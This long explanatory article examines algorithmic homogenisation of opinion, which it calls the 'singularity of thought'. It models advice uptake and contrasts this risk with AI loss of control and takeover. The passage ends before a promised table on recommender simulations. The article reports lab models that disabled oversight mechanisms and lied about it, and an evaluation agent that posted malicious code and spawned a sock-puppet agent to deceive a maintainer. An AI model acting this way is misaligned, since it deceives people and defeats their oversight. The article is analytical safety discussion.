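# Algorithmic homogenisation of opinion: the "singularity of thought" as a risk distinct from loss of control

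## What opinion homogenisation means and where "singularity of thought" comes from

Opinion homogenisation is a fall in the spread of opinions across a population, whether or not the average opinion changes. A national school curriculum can cause it, as can having only two television channels. In algorithmic homogenisation, the cause is software. Many people now get their news, entertainment and advice through a small number of recommender systems and chatbots, and some writers fear that this will lead them to think the same things. "Singularity of thought" is an informal phrase for the extreme case, in which people defer to a few AI systems and independent views almost disappear. This risk is distinct from the more familiar worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. Opinions could become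 uniform even if every system did exactly what its owners asked.

### How the software comes between people and information

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the posts, videos, songs or articles each user sees. It typically starts by selecting a few hundred candidates from a much larger stock. It then estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, or watch it to the end, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. It bases these estimates on records of what the user and similar users have done before. Two people with different histories therefore see different lists in the same app, and neither sees what the ranking left out.

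Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, argues that the more data the systems hold on individuals, the more alike those individuals' surroundings become, though one might expect more data to scatter people into ever smaller niches. Leek's evidence comes from shopping streets, hit songs and films, which are matters of taste, so it is at most suggestive about what people believe.

A chatbot composes its own text instead of ranking other people's. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that developers first train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. In later stages, called post-training, they use example answers and ratings to turn the model into an assistant. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that both stages favour the commonplace,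 because prediction favours likely continuations over rare ones and training on human ratings has further reduced variety of style. The argument about prediction is slightly incomplete. If a model predicted perfectly, and its developer drew outputs in proportion to their probability, rare continuations would appear as often as they do in human writing. The narrowing must therefore come from imperfect prediction, from settings that favour the likeliest words, or from post-training.

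The form in which the user gets the result matters most for opinion. A feed or a page of search results gives the reader several items to compare, however skewed the selection, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) builds on this difference. It argues that people hand over the work of gathering and weighing evidence to a model and treat its single synthesised output as a primary source of truth, and that the model then acts as a "prism" that compresses variation. The account needs both deference and compression, because people who didn't defer to the model would read its bland answers and keep their existing beliefs.

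### The phrase and its relatives

The phrase "singularity of thought" comes from marketing, in Aemula's *Singularity* (2025), the 5 June issue of a weekly newsletter in which the company recommends independent writers. "We are nearing a singularity of thought, not of intelligence," the company wrote. Aemula considers language models powerful but is uncertain whether they will set off a runaway towards superintelligence. It sees a subtler danger in people ceding their judgement to a handful of proprietary models because it is convenient. It argues that dissenting voices then struggle to take hold, models repeat the biases in their training data at scale, and one confident answer replaces nuance.

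Aemula offered no data for this claim, and its next paragraph presents its own product as the defence. The product is a publishing platform where readers pay one subscription for the work of many independent journalists. Hypepotamus' *Is The Future Of Journalism Decentralized...And Less Polarized?* (2024), a profile of the Atlanta startup, listed the price as $10 a month. In *The Third Path* (2026), Aemula admitted that it has an incentive to dwell on the flaws of the systems it hopes to replace. It was referring to Substack and traditional newsrooms, but the same incentive applies to chatbots. The piece also reports that writers on the platform had by then earned a total of $13,800. The claim may still be true, but the support for it has to come from somewhere else.

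The phrase "singularity of thought" plays on the technological singularity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

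A singularity of thought doesn't meet that standard, because it requires only convenient software and people willing to defer to it, not superhuman intelligence. Aemula also uses the metaphor differently. Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails, whereas Aemula's is a convergence of opinion that would make people's views fairly easy to predict from the chatbot's answers. Vinge came closest to this later idea when he remarked in passing that one symptom of the approaching singularity would be ideas spreading ever faster, so that even the most radical quickly became commonplace.

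"Singularity of thought" is not an established term. Web and news searches for the exact phrase find no other writer who uses it, earlier or later, though such searches can easily miss an academic paper. The fear itself is far more common. Two months before Aemula's newsletter, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff made much the same complaint in *AI Could Move Society Toward Its Standardization to the Mean* (2025), arguing that AI pushes both people and politics towards the most probable outcome. Price, in *Default is Destiny*, makes a similar joke about "the Wrong Singularity", a feedback loop that degrades the stock of information itself. Sourati and colleagues present the academic version in a paper that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2026. As Grimmett notes in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, the journal ran it as an opinion paper. Its argument draws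 on other people's experiments and depends on their quality.

### Spread, average and style

Testing any of this requires a definition of homogenisation that would let a measurement show it isn't happening. Suppose each person's opinion on a question is a number from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly for). The spread of opinion is then the variance of those numbers, or its square root, the standard deviation. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the opinions of two people chosen at random. Homogenisation, on this definition, means that this average has fallen, so two strangers typically disagree by less than they used to.

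Some opinions can't be placed on a line. For a question such as what caused a war, one can count the distinct answers in circulation or measure how similar two people's answers are on average. The same definition of homogenisation applies. But any two answers to the same question share something, so a measured similarity means little until one compares it with a baseline, the similarity expected without the effect under study.

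Persuasion is a shift in average opinion, and it can happen without narrowing the spread of opinion. If everyone moves ten points towards "for", the average rises by ten and the spread stays the same. The spread can also narrow without a shift in the average, and the design of a recent field experiment illustrates this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. After four ordinary weeks, some of them spent eight weeks with a chatbot covertly instructed to argue against their existing position on a universal basic income. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. If supporters and opponents were equally numerous and equally movable, supporters would become less favourable and opponents more so, leaving the average unchanged and reducing the spread by about 3 per cent. This tiny effect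 would not show up in a poll that tracked only the average, but it would be pure homogenisation.

Polarisation here means an increase in the spread of opinion, the opposite of homogenisation, but other writers use the word in many ways. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues) distinguishes nine phenomena that go by the name and suggests a measure for each. The related *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2013) lists ten ways to characterise both polarisation and diversity, since both terms describe how attitudes are distributed across a population.

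The distinctions matter because a single number can obscure two opposite movements. Suppose two equal camps are centred on 30 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of the whole population is 22.4. If the camps move to 25 and 75 and the standard deviation within each drops to 2, the overall figure rises to 25.1. The population has polarised, while each camp has become far more uniform. The overall figure is therefore the relevant measure for people who fear a single global orthodoxy, while those who fear conformity among their neighbours need the figure for each camp.

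Similar wording is a separate matter, because it concerns style. Nature Asia reports a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Zhivar Sourati and other researchers analysed more than 880,000 texts, from Reddit stories to political speeches, and had three language models rewrite thousands of them. Use of the models reduced the variation in people's language, which makes it harder to learn about a person from their prose. But if two neighbours ask the same chatbot to polish their letters, one for a new road and one against it, the letters will sound alike and still disagree. Sourati and colleagues treat language, perspective and reasoning as separate dimensions of diversity. Evidence about language is much the easiest to collect, but it can't substitute for evidence about belief.

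### The uptake model

A small piece of algebra holds the argument together. A person with opinion *x* asks a question, gets the answer *a*, and moves to a new opinion *y*:

y = (1 − w)x + wa

The number *w* is uptake, which measures how far the person moves towards the answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Psychologists call this the weight of advice. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues explain in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* that the measure treats the revised judgement as a weighted average of the prior belief and the advice, as in the equation above.

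If uptake is the same for everyone, the spread of the new opinions is

Var(y) = (1 − w)² Var(x) + w² Var(a) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(x, a)

The first term is what remains of people's original disagreement. The second is the variety that the answers add. The third depends on the covariance of *x* and *a*, that is, on whether people who start high also tend to get high answers.

Suppose half the population stands at 20 and half at 80, so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 30. Everyone asks the same chatbot, which tells everyone 60, and uptake is one third. People at 20 move to 33.3 and people at 80 move to 73.3, so the standard deviation falls to 20. Because everyone got the same answer, the second and third terms are zero and the spread shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − w, whatever the answer is. If the chatbot had told everyone 50, the average would not have moved but the standard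 deviation would still have fallen to 20, so a centrist chatbot homogenises opinion as much as a biased one.

Other patterns of answers give other results, again with an uptake of one third:

| What people hear | People at 20 move to | People at 80 move to | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears 60 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 20 |
| Each person hears the view of a random member of the population | 20 or 40 | 60 or 80 | 50 | 22.4 |
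| Each person hears their own view | 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| People at 20 hear 5, people at 80 hear 95 | 15 | 85 | 50 | 35 |

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, is the case where *a* equals *x*. The equation then gives y = x, so the spread of opinion doesn't narrow, however much users trust the chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' beliefs almost 50 per cent more than other people do when judging the same situation, and warns of entrenchment, in which beliefs become harder to change. The model has no variable for confidence, but entrenchment would show up later as a lower uptake of whatever the person hears next. Answers more extreme than the user's own view have a worse effect, because they widen the spread, from 30 to 35 in the example.

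People took advice long before there were chatbots, and listening to a stranger drawn at random from the population also narrows the spread of opinion, from 30 to 22.4. Measured against that baseline, the single chatbot accounts for only 2.4 points of the ten-point drop. But few people consult random strangers. They ask friends, who tend to agree with them, and advice from someone who agrees does not change the spread. How much homogenisation a chatbot adds therefore depends a good deal on whom it replaces.

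*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises recent evidence that people use advice to the same extent whether the adviser is artificial or human. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) puts the weight of advice at 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. If these results hold generally, chatbots probably differ from human advisers mainly in how many people the same adviser reaches, rather than in how much people follow the advice.

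One third is a reasonable value for *w* in an example. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and finds that people moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good quality. Most such experiments ask for numerical estimates, such as the distance between two cities, so the results may not apply to convictions, such as those about abortion.

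Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another human, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ measurably between the conditions. Participants may have taken almost none of the advice, or the chatbots may have suggested something close to what they already intended, which would fit with their rating the chatbots as more sycophantic. Only in the second case would a chatbot that stopped flattering people be likely to change their donations.

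People also differ in how far they move. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, and let them revise. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two portfolios passed through to the final choices. But 19 per cent of participants changed nothing, while those who did revise typically went about halfway. Unequal uptake like this makes the spread of opinion narrow less. In the earlier example, with camps at 20 and 80 all hearing 60, if half of each camp ignores the answer and the other half moves two thirds of the way, average uptake is still one third. But the standard deviation falls only to 22.6 instead of 20, because new gaps open within each camp between those who move and those who don't.

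So far this describes one answer to one question. The effect of asking repeatedly depends on what one assumes about people, and here the uptake model connects to an older literature that *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reviews. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' until they reach consensus. A chatbot that everyone consults is like a shared neighbour whose opinion never changes. If people hear the answer 60 five times, with an uptake of one third each time, the standard deviation of their opinions falls from 30 to below 4.

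In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people stay attached to the opinion they started with. Suppose each round leaves a person halfway between that original opinion and the point to which the uptake model would take them. The standard deviation then levels off at 22.5, however often they ask. In models of bounded confidence, people ignore views too far from their own. If the limit is 30 points, people at 20 ignore an answer of 60 while people at 80 eventually adopt it, which leaves two clusters. All these models use the same, or nearly the same, equation for a single round, so a laboratory result from one conversation cannot show which long-run outcome to expect.

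### The argument in five premises

The case for a singularity of thought, or for some milder version of it, needs five claims.

1. **Many people rely on few systems.** If only three people in ten had asked the chatbot in the first example, the standard deviation would have fallen from 30 to 27.4 instead of 20. Reliance also has to reach the questions on which people hold opinions. Using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet does not count.

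2. **The systems answer alike.** They must give similar answers to different users and, if people spread themselves over several products, similar answers across products. In the model, both the variance of *a* and its covariance with *x* have to be small. Random variety in the answers is a weaker protection than it looks, as the row with the stranger shows. To preserve the original spread, the answers have to track what different people already think.

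3. **Users take the answers on.** Uptake has to be well above zero for beliefs and values, outside the laboratory, when nobody has told the user to consider the advice.

4. **The range of opinion narrows and stays narrow.** This does not follow automatically from a high uptake. People also talk to each other, live through different things and fall back on old convictions. Narrowing on one question may leave the next one untouched.

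5. **The narrowing does serious harm.** Spread also falls when people give up a false belief, and nobody mourns the variety of opinion that once existed about whether smoking causes cancer. A defender of diverse opinion, from John Stuart Mill onwards, owes an account of when the loss matters.

Sourati and colleagues touch on all five claims. They describe a few dominant commercial platforms, whose outputs mirror the most common patterns in the training data. Users absorb those patterns into their own speech and thought, a feedback loop reinforces the effect, and society loses some of the cognitive diversity that they think collective intelligence depends on. This is persuasive as a single story, but less so once we consider that all five claims must be true together. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of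 about one in three. The claims are also matters of degree, so moderate reliance and moderate uptake might still cause a worrying loss of diversity, though one well short of a singularity.

Critics of chatbots sometimes complain both that the systems flatter each user's existing views and that they lead everyone to the same view. On any one question, the more a chatbot does the first, the less it can do the second. Both complaints can be true on different questions. For example, a chatbot might flatter users' political views but give everyone the same answer about what makes a good cover letter. Evidence of sycophancy is still evidence against the claim that the systems answer alike, at least on the topics where researchers found it.

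## How the risk differs from losing control of AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest to an official definition of loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control and tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

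A footnote limits their discussion to "active" loss of control and excludes a "passive" kind, in which society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control fades without any system resisting it. Here, too, only the active kind counts as loss of control. Some writers reject this restriction, and their objection is the most serious challenge to treating the two risks as distinct.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training chatbots on human ratings who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the fear of losing control of AI in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by telling the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would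 be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if nobody did, a takeover would be a sort of end to human sovereignty.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

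Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because their evidence ended in December 2025, when agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

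### Six points of comparison

| | Loss of control | Opinion homogenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI act against its operators? | Yes, by definition | It doesn't have to |
| Who holds power afterwards? | AI systems | The same people as before, or whoever sets the answers |
| How fast does it happen? | Anything from months to decades | Probably years, as the habit of asking spreads |
| Would anyone notice? | Systems may hide the preparations, but the outcome would be hard to miss | A survey would find it, but people living through it may see only agreement |
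| Does an obedient, well-meaning AI remove the risk? | Mostly | No, and it may make things worse |
| Can people undo it? | Not at an acceptable cost, by definition | In principle, while other views survive somewhere |

The two risks differ most in the capabilities they require of an AI. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including an AI's ability to deceive, evade oversight, tell whether it is being tested, and copy itself to new computers. Homogenisation requires almost none of them. A chatbot that only replied to messages, forgot every conversation and couldn't run code might still narrow opinion if enough people asked it the same questions and believed the answers. The risk therefore doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable, although more capable AI gives people better reasons to believe it.

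It is harder to say who would hold power in a country where opinion had converged. Elections would still take place and ministers would still sign the laws, but voters would agree with each other more than they otherwise would have. Some influence would pass to whoever decides what the AI assistants say. If developers set the answers without any political purpose, perhaps nobody would be exercising that influence deliberately.

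Speed is the weakest of the six differences, because loss of control, like the homogenisation of opinion, could happen slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

A system that is escaping control may conceal this. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. A narrowing of opinion isn't hidden, and a pollster who asked the same questions every year would find it. But agreement doesn't look like a malfunction, because a person whose friends have all reached the same conclusion will usually take this as a sign that the conclusion is right.

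The fifth row matters most to AI developers, since so much safety research aims to make systems do what people intend. In the uptake model, giving everyone the same answer narrows opinion whatever the system's motives. Good conduct might increase uptake, since people in the meta-analysis of advice-taking moved further towards advice from an apparently good adviser than from an apparently poor one. At the rates it found, a single shared answer would reduce a standard deviation of 30 to 15.6 with the good adviser, but only to 20.4 with the poor one. An assistant that users trusted would therefore homogenise their opinions faster than one they distrusted. A well-meaning assistant could also try to preserve variety, for instance by laying out several views, but its developers would have to design it to do so, and users who wanted a quick answer might not like it.

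The difference in the last row is partly an artefact of the definitions. If engineers regained control of a runaway system within an afternoon, the episode wouldn't count as loss of control under the official definition, whereas a fall in the diversity of opinion counts as homogenisation however brief it is. It would be fairer to compare loss of control with the extreme case in which independent views have almost disappeared, and nobody yet knows how long that would last.

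### Four test cases

The two risks can be harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. A useful test is to ask whether people could switch the AI off, and whether doing so would help.

Suppose everyone consults the same few AI assistants, which answer accurately and do exactly what their owners ask. The government orders the owners to shut them down, and they shut down. Nobody has lost control of the assistants, but people's opinions have become more alike and stay that way, because the shutdown doesn't restore the old disagreements. The assistants' accuracy makes this less worrying on questions of fact. But some questions, such as how far to trade liberty for safety, may have no correct answer, and on those the assistants would only be replacing many answers with one.

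Loss of control can happen without any narrowing of opinion. Suppose a rogue system copies itself onto servers around the world, resists removal and cannot be switched off, in a society where people disagree about everything, including whether the system is dangerous. Diversity of opinion gives modest protection here because it makes an early alarm more likely, but a divided public may also take longer to settle on a response. Once the system was in charge, people could go on disagreeing for as long as it let them, but their disagreement would make no difference.

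Suppose that in another society, a company or a government quietly steers every assistant towards its own policies, and only it can switch the assistants off. Because somebody is in control, the case falls outside the official definition of loss of control. It is instead a concentration of human power, achieved through homogenisation. The citizens may feel as helpless as they would under a rogue machine, but better engineering won't help them, since a perfectly obedient system also obeys a censor, so any remedy has to come from law and politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same danger in well-intentioned regulation. If states become the main arbiters of acceptable expression in a culture that AI dominates, they gain unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world.

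Steering doesn't always narrow opinion, though. A ruler who wanted a divided opposition could widen the range of opinion by having the assistants give each camp a more extreme version of its own view.

The hardest case is a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, that gets its way by persuasion. The switch would work, but the people in charge of it would no longer want to use it. A safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute has already produced a small example of the technique, which Christiano described in his lectures and Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude was given a challenge and posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product to make the request seem reasonable.

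That agent faked agreement to win over one person and did not need to change public opinion. A system with larger goals might also need to convince only a few executives or officials, in which case persuasion would lead to loss of control without any narrowing of opinion that a poll could detect. If it instead won over most of the electorate, both risks would occur together, because the system would have taken control by narrowing opinion.

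Persuasion also makes loss of control harder to define. If a system has persuaded its operators to share its goals, it is no longer acting against their will. To call this loss of control, we have to ask what they would have wanted without the system's influence. Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea in their account of autonomy, which requires that people's values be their own and not the product of manipulation or deception. But honest assistants also change what people want, so deception is probably the best place to draw the line, although this doesn't cover a system that persuades with carefully chosen true facts.

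### How shared beliefs could weaken oversight

The two risks can also connect when no system is trying to persuade anyone. Human oversight of AI requires someone who notices a problem, trusts their own judgement enough to object, and has the authority to act. Heavy reliance on AI could weaken the first two, and some evidence suggests it does.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In a clinical study, three months after doctors began to use AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%.

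Those results concern individuals who rely on a tool. Shared beliefs add another problem, because the point of having several overseers is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fault. If they judge independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same assistant's idea of what a fault looks like, the chance that all five miss it could approach 50%.

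Beliefs also affect how much authority people give AI. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that bear on loss of control: how critical the surroundings are (a power grid, for example), what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Managers, officials and ultimately voters decide these things. If most of them got their view of AI's safety from AI assistants that were mistakenly reassuring, permissions could widen with hardly anyone objecting, even if the assistants weren't plotting anything.

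Homogenisation could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A public that had converged on the view that AI is dangerous would presumably insist on tighter oversight than a divided one. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether one widely shared opinion happened to be correct. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that weakened judgement could add up to society-wide effects highly speculative, and note that nobody has a method for measuring such effects. That seems fair, since the experiments support the first step in the argument and nobody has tested the rest.

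### Where it stands among accounts of catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) defines an existential risk as the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and contrasts two routes to it. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

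Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations have weakened society for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Opinion homogenisation seems to belong on this route because it is gradual and each step looks harmless, but Kasirzadeh's 2040 story describes the opposite problem, too little agreement. People in the story live in personalised bubbles of belief and have lost any shared way of checking facts, and their divisions make it harder to restore order after the blackout. A story about homogenisation would need a different mechanism, perhaps a shared error that does no harm until a crisis arrives.

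Gradual disempowerment is the borderline case. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. That need disappears as AI takes over the work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some states funded by oil. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would bring them more wealth. Eventually, humans would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

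The argument about culture is similar. An ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could get. If AI systems can create, select and spread ideas without much human help, that limit no longer holds.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift could occur even if every AI successfully pursues the goals it has been given, and that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". Gradual disempowerment resembles homogenisation in these respects, but it would end in a permanent loss of human power, as loss of control would.

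In the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence because nobody needs their work any more, whatever they happen to think. A population could disagree about everything and still be powerless in this way, while a like-minded population that still ran the factories, paid the taxes and staffed the army would keep its leverage over the state. Kulveit and colleagues also don't predict that opinions will converge, and they list more polarising political narratives among the effects of faster cultural change.

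In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible. A singularity of thought would fit this category only if it stopped technical progress, which it might not do if AI systems carried on the research. It seems closer to another of Bostrom's categories, "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches maturity but in a form that is irredeemably bad.

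In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord discussed civilisations that survive but become locked into a terrible form. Lock-in here means a state of beliefs or values that sustains itself and is very hard to leave. Ord sorted these dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody does, but people can't coordinate to escape, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as a government that steered every AI assistant might. In the third, the inhabitants want the world they have, but are mistaken. A singularity of thought would be of this third kind, if it were a dystopia at all. It would be unusually hard to argue about because its inhabitants would sincerely deny that anything had gone wrong, as would people in a society that had found the right answers.

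### Three objections

"Catastrophe" may seem too strong a word for the homogenisation of opinion. People who think alike are perhaps duller and more error-prone than people who don't, but they are alive and can change their minds. Kasirzadeh faces a similar objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so failures spread as COVID-19 did. That reply only slightly strengthens the case for calling homogenisation a catastrophe. A few global assistants could link populations whose beliefs used to develop separately, but even a worldwide convergence of belief isn't a collapse.

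Jedlička (2026) strengthens the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that their scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies interpret new technologies, quarrel over them and organise against them, so the path may branch or reverse. One mechanism Jedlička lists is reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom. People who felt that chatbots were making everyone think alike might adopt unusual opinions to show that they were free to do so.

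The objection arguably fails against a singularity of thought, because opposition needs people who think differently and very few would be left. It holds for any milder narrowing of opinion, which would still leave plenty of dissenters. Moderate homogenisation is a social harm, possibly a large one, in the same category as bad schooling and concentrated ownership of the press. Homogenisation would belong in the same category as extinction only if it were both extreme and permanent.

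A more difficult objection is that people who can no longer judge for themselves have already lost control, so the two risks are not distinct. Several sources support this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control, and mentions gradual disempowerment as one way it could happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as "gradual loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that the limits of human ability matter more than the capabilities of AI systems.

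Loss of control can reasonably be defined this broadly, but deferring to machines is still different from thinking alike. In the uptake model, an uptake of 1 means that everyone believes whatever their assistant tells them, so opinions vary exactly as much as the assistants' answers do. If the assistants give different people very different answers, opinion stays as varied as ever even though nobody is thinking for themselves, which is passive loss of control without homogenisation. Opinion can also narrow without any loss of control, as when scientists examine the same evidence and independently reach the same conclusion.

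The objection succeeds in the limiting case. In a singularity of thought, people defer to AI systems almost completely and the systems give nearly identical answers, so anyone who counts passive loss of control as loss of control should count this as an instance of it. It is still distinct from *active* loss of control, in which systems resist correction. The distinction also still matters in practice, because a shutdown mechanism that always worked would deal with a rogue system but would not reduce deference.

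The last objection is that people who worry about one risk may be drawing time and money away from the other. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. They think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They see the models as social and cultural technologies, like markets, bureaucracies, libraries and languages, and argue that a chatbot puts its user into a relationship with the many people who wrote its training text. The philosopher Shannon Vallor takes a related view in *The AI Mirror* (2024), likening today's systems to mirrors that reflect the recorded past. She worries more about people surrendering their own judgement than about machines turning on them.

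People who think a takeover is near have the opposite priorities. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the ethical risks raised by researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own concerns. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the danger called for an immediate response and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

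Neither side's argument settles the matter. Models could be dangerous even if Farrell and Shalizi are right that they have no motives of their own. The agent that invented a second user was working on a challenge that somebody had set it, and that human-supplied goal was enough to produce the deception. On the other hand, the coin-flip estimate is one expert's judgement, and other experts think such scenarios implausible. Even if takeover is a myth, the claim that homogenisation is real needs its own evidence.

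It is unclear how much the two causes compete. Measuring the spread of opinion requires survey researchers and access to records of what people ask, while preventing a takeover requires engineers who can test and contain models. Kasirzadeh proposes doing both kinds of work side by side, with central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of bodies watching for harms that build up across sectors. The two causes probably compete most for newspaper space, philanthropic money and legislators' time.

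For someone who could work on either risk, the choice depends mostly on how likely an AI takeover is and how soon it might happen. If Christiano's odds are about right, takeover should come first, because opinion narrows over years and people can probably reverse the narrowing, at least in its early stages. If the odds are one in a thousand, the ranking is much less obvious. People who rank the two risks differently disagree more about the facts of AI than about the value of independent thought. Even someone who accepts Christiano's odds has a reason to care whether the people who check AI systems form their judgements independently of those systems and of each other, which is one small part of the homogenisation problem.

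## Recommender systems and the range of what people see and believe

Recommender systems are a good place to start testing the premises because researchers have studied them for much longer than chatbots. To narrow opinion, a recommender would first have to narrow what people see, and that would then have to change what they think. The evidence is considerably better for the first step than for the second.

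### How popularity feeds on itself

A recommender trained on past choices ranks popular items high in the list, where more people notice and choose them. The next time the developer trains the system, those items are even more popular in the data. A slight tendency to pick items near the top of the list is enough to cause this, even if nobody's taste changes.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduced this loop to two products and two numbers. Left alone, each customer picks the white product with probability *p* and otherwise the black one. The recommender suggests whichever has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability *r*. If white is ahead, the chance that the next customer buys white is

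p(1 − r) + r

and if black is ahead, it is only p(1 − r).

Suppose customers left alone would choose white 70% of the time, and they accept half of all recommendations. If white gets ahead and stays there, it ends up with 85% of sales. If black does, white gets only 35% and black gets 65%. The products start level, so luck in the first few sales strongly affects which one leads. White wins about 73% of the time and black about 27%. Neither outcome matches customers' true preference of 70 to 30, so a new recommender trained on the sales records would learn a mix of what customers prefer and what the previous recommender led them to buy.

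Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated a larger market, with 50 customers and 50 products scattered across a map of tastes. Customers preferred products close to them on the map but knew of only a few, mostly mainstream ones near the centre. A recommendation made the customer permanently aware of a product and made it more appealing for that one purchase. The basic recommender suggested whatever was most popular among customers with similar purchase histories. A second version also used those customers' purchases but gave less weight to products that were popular overall.

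The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are. It is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales.

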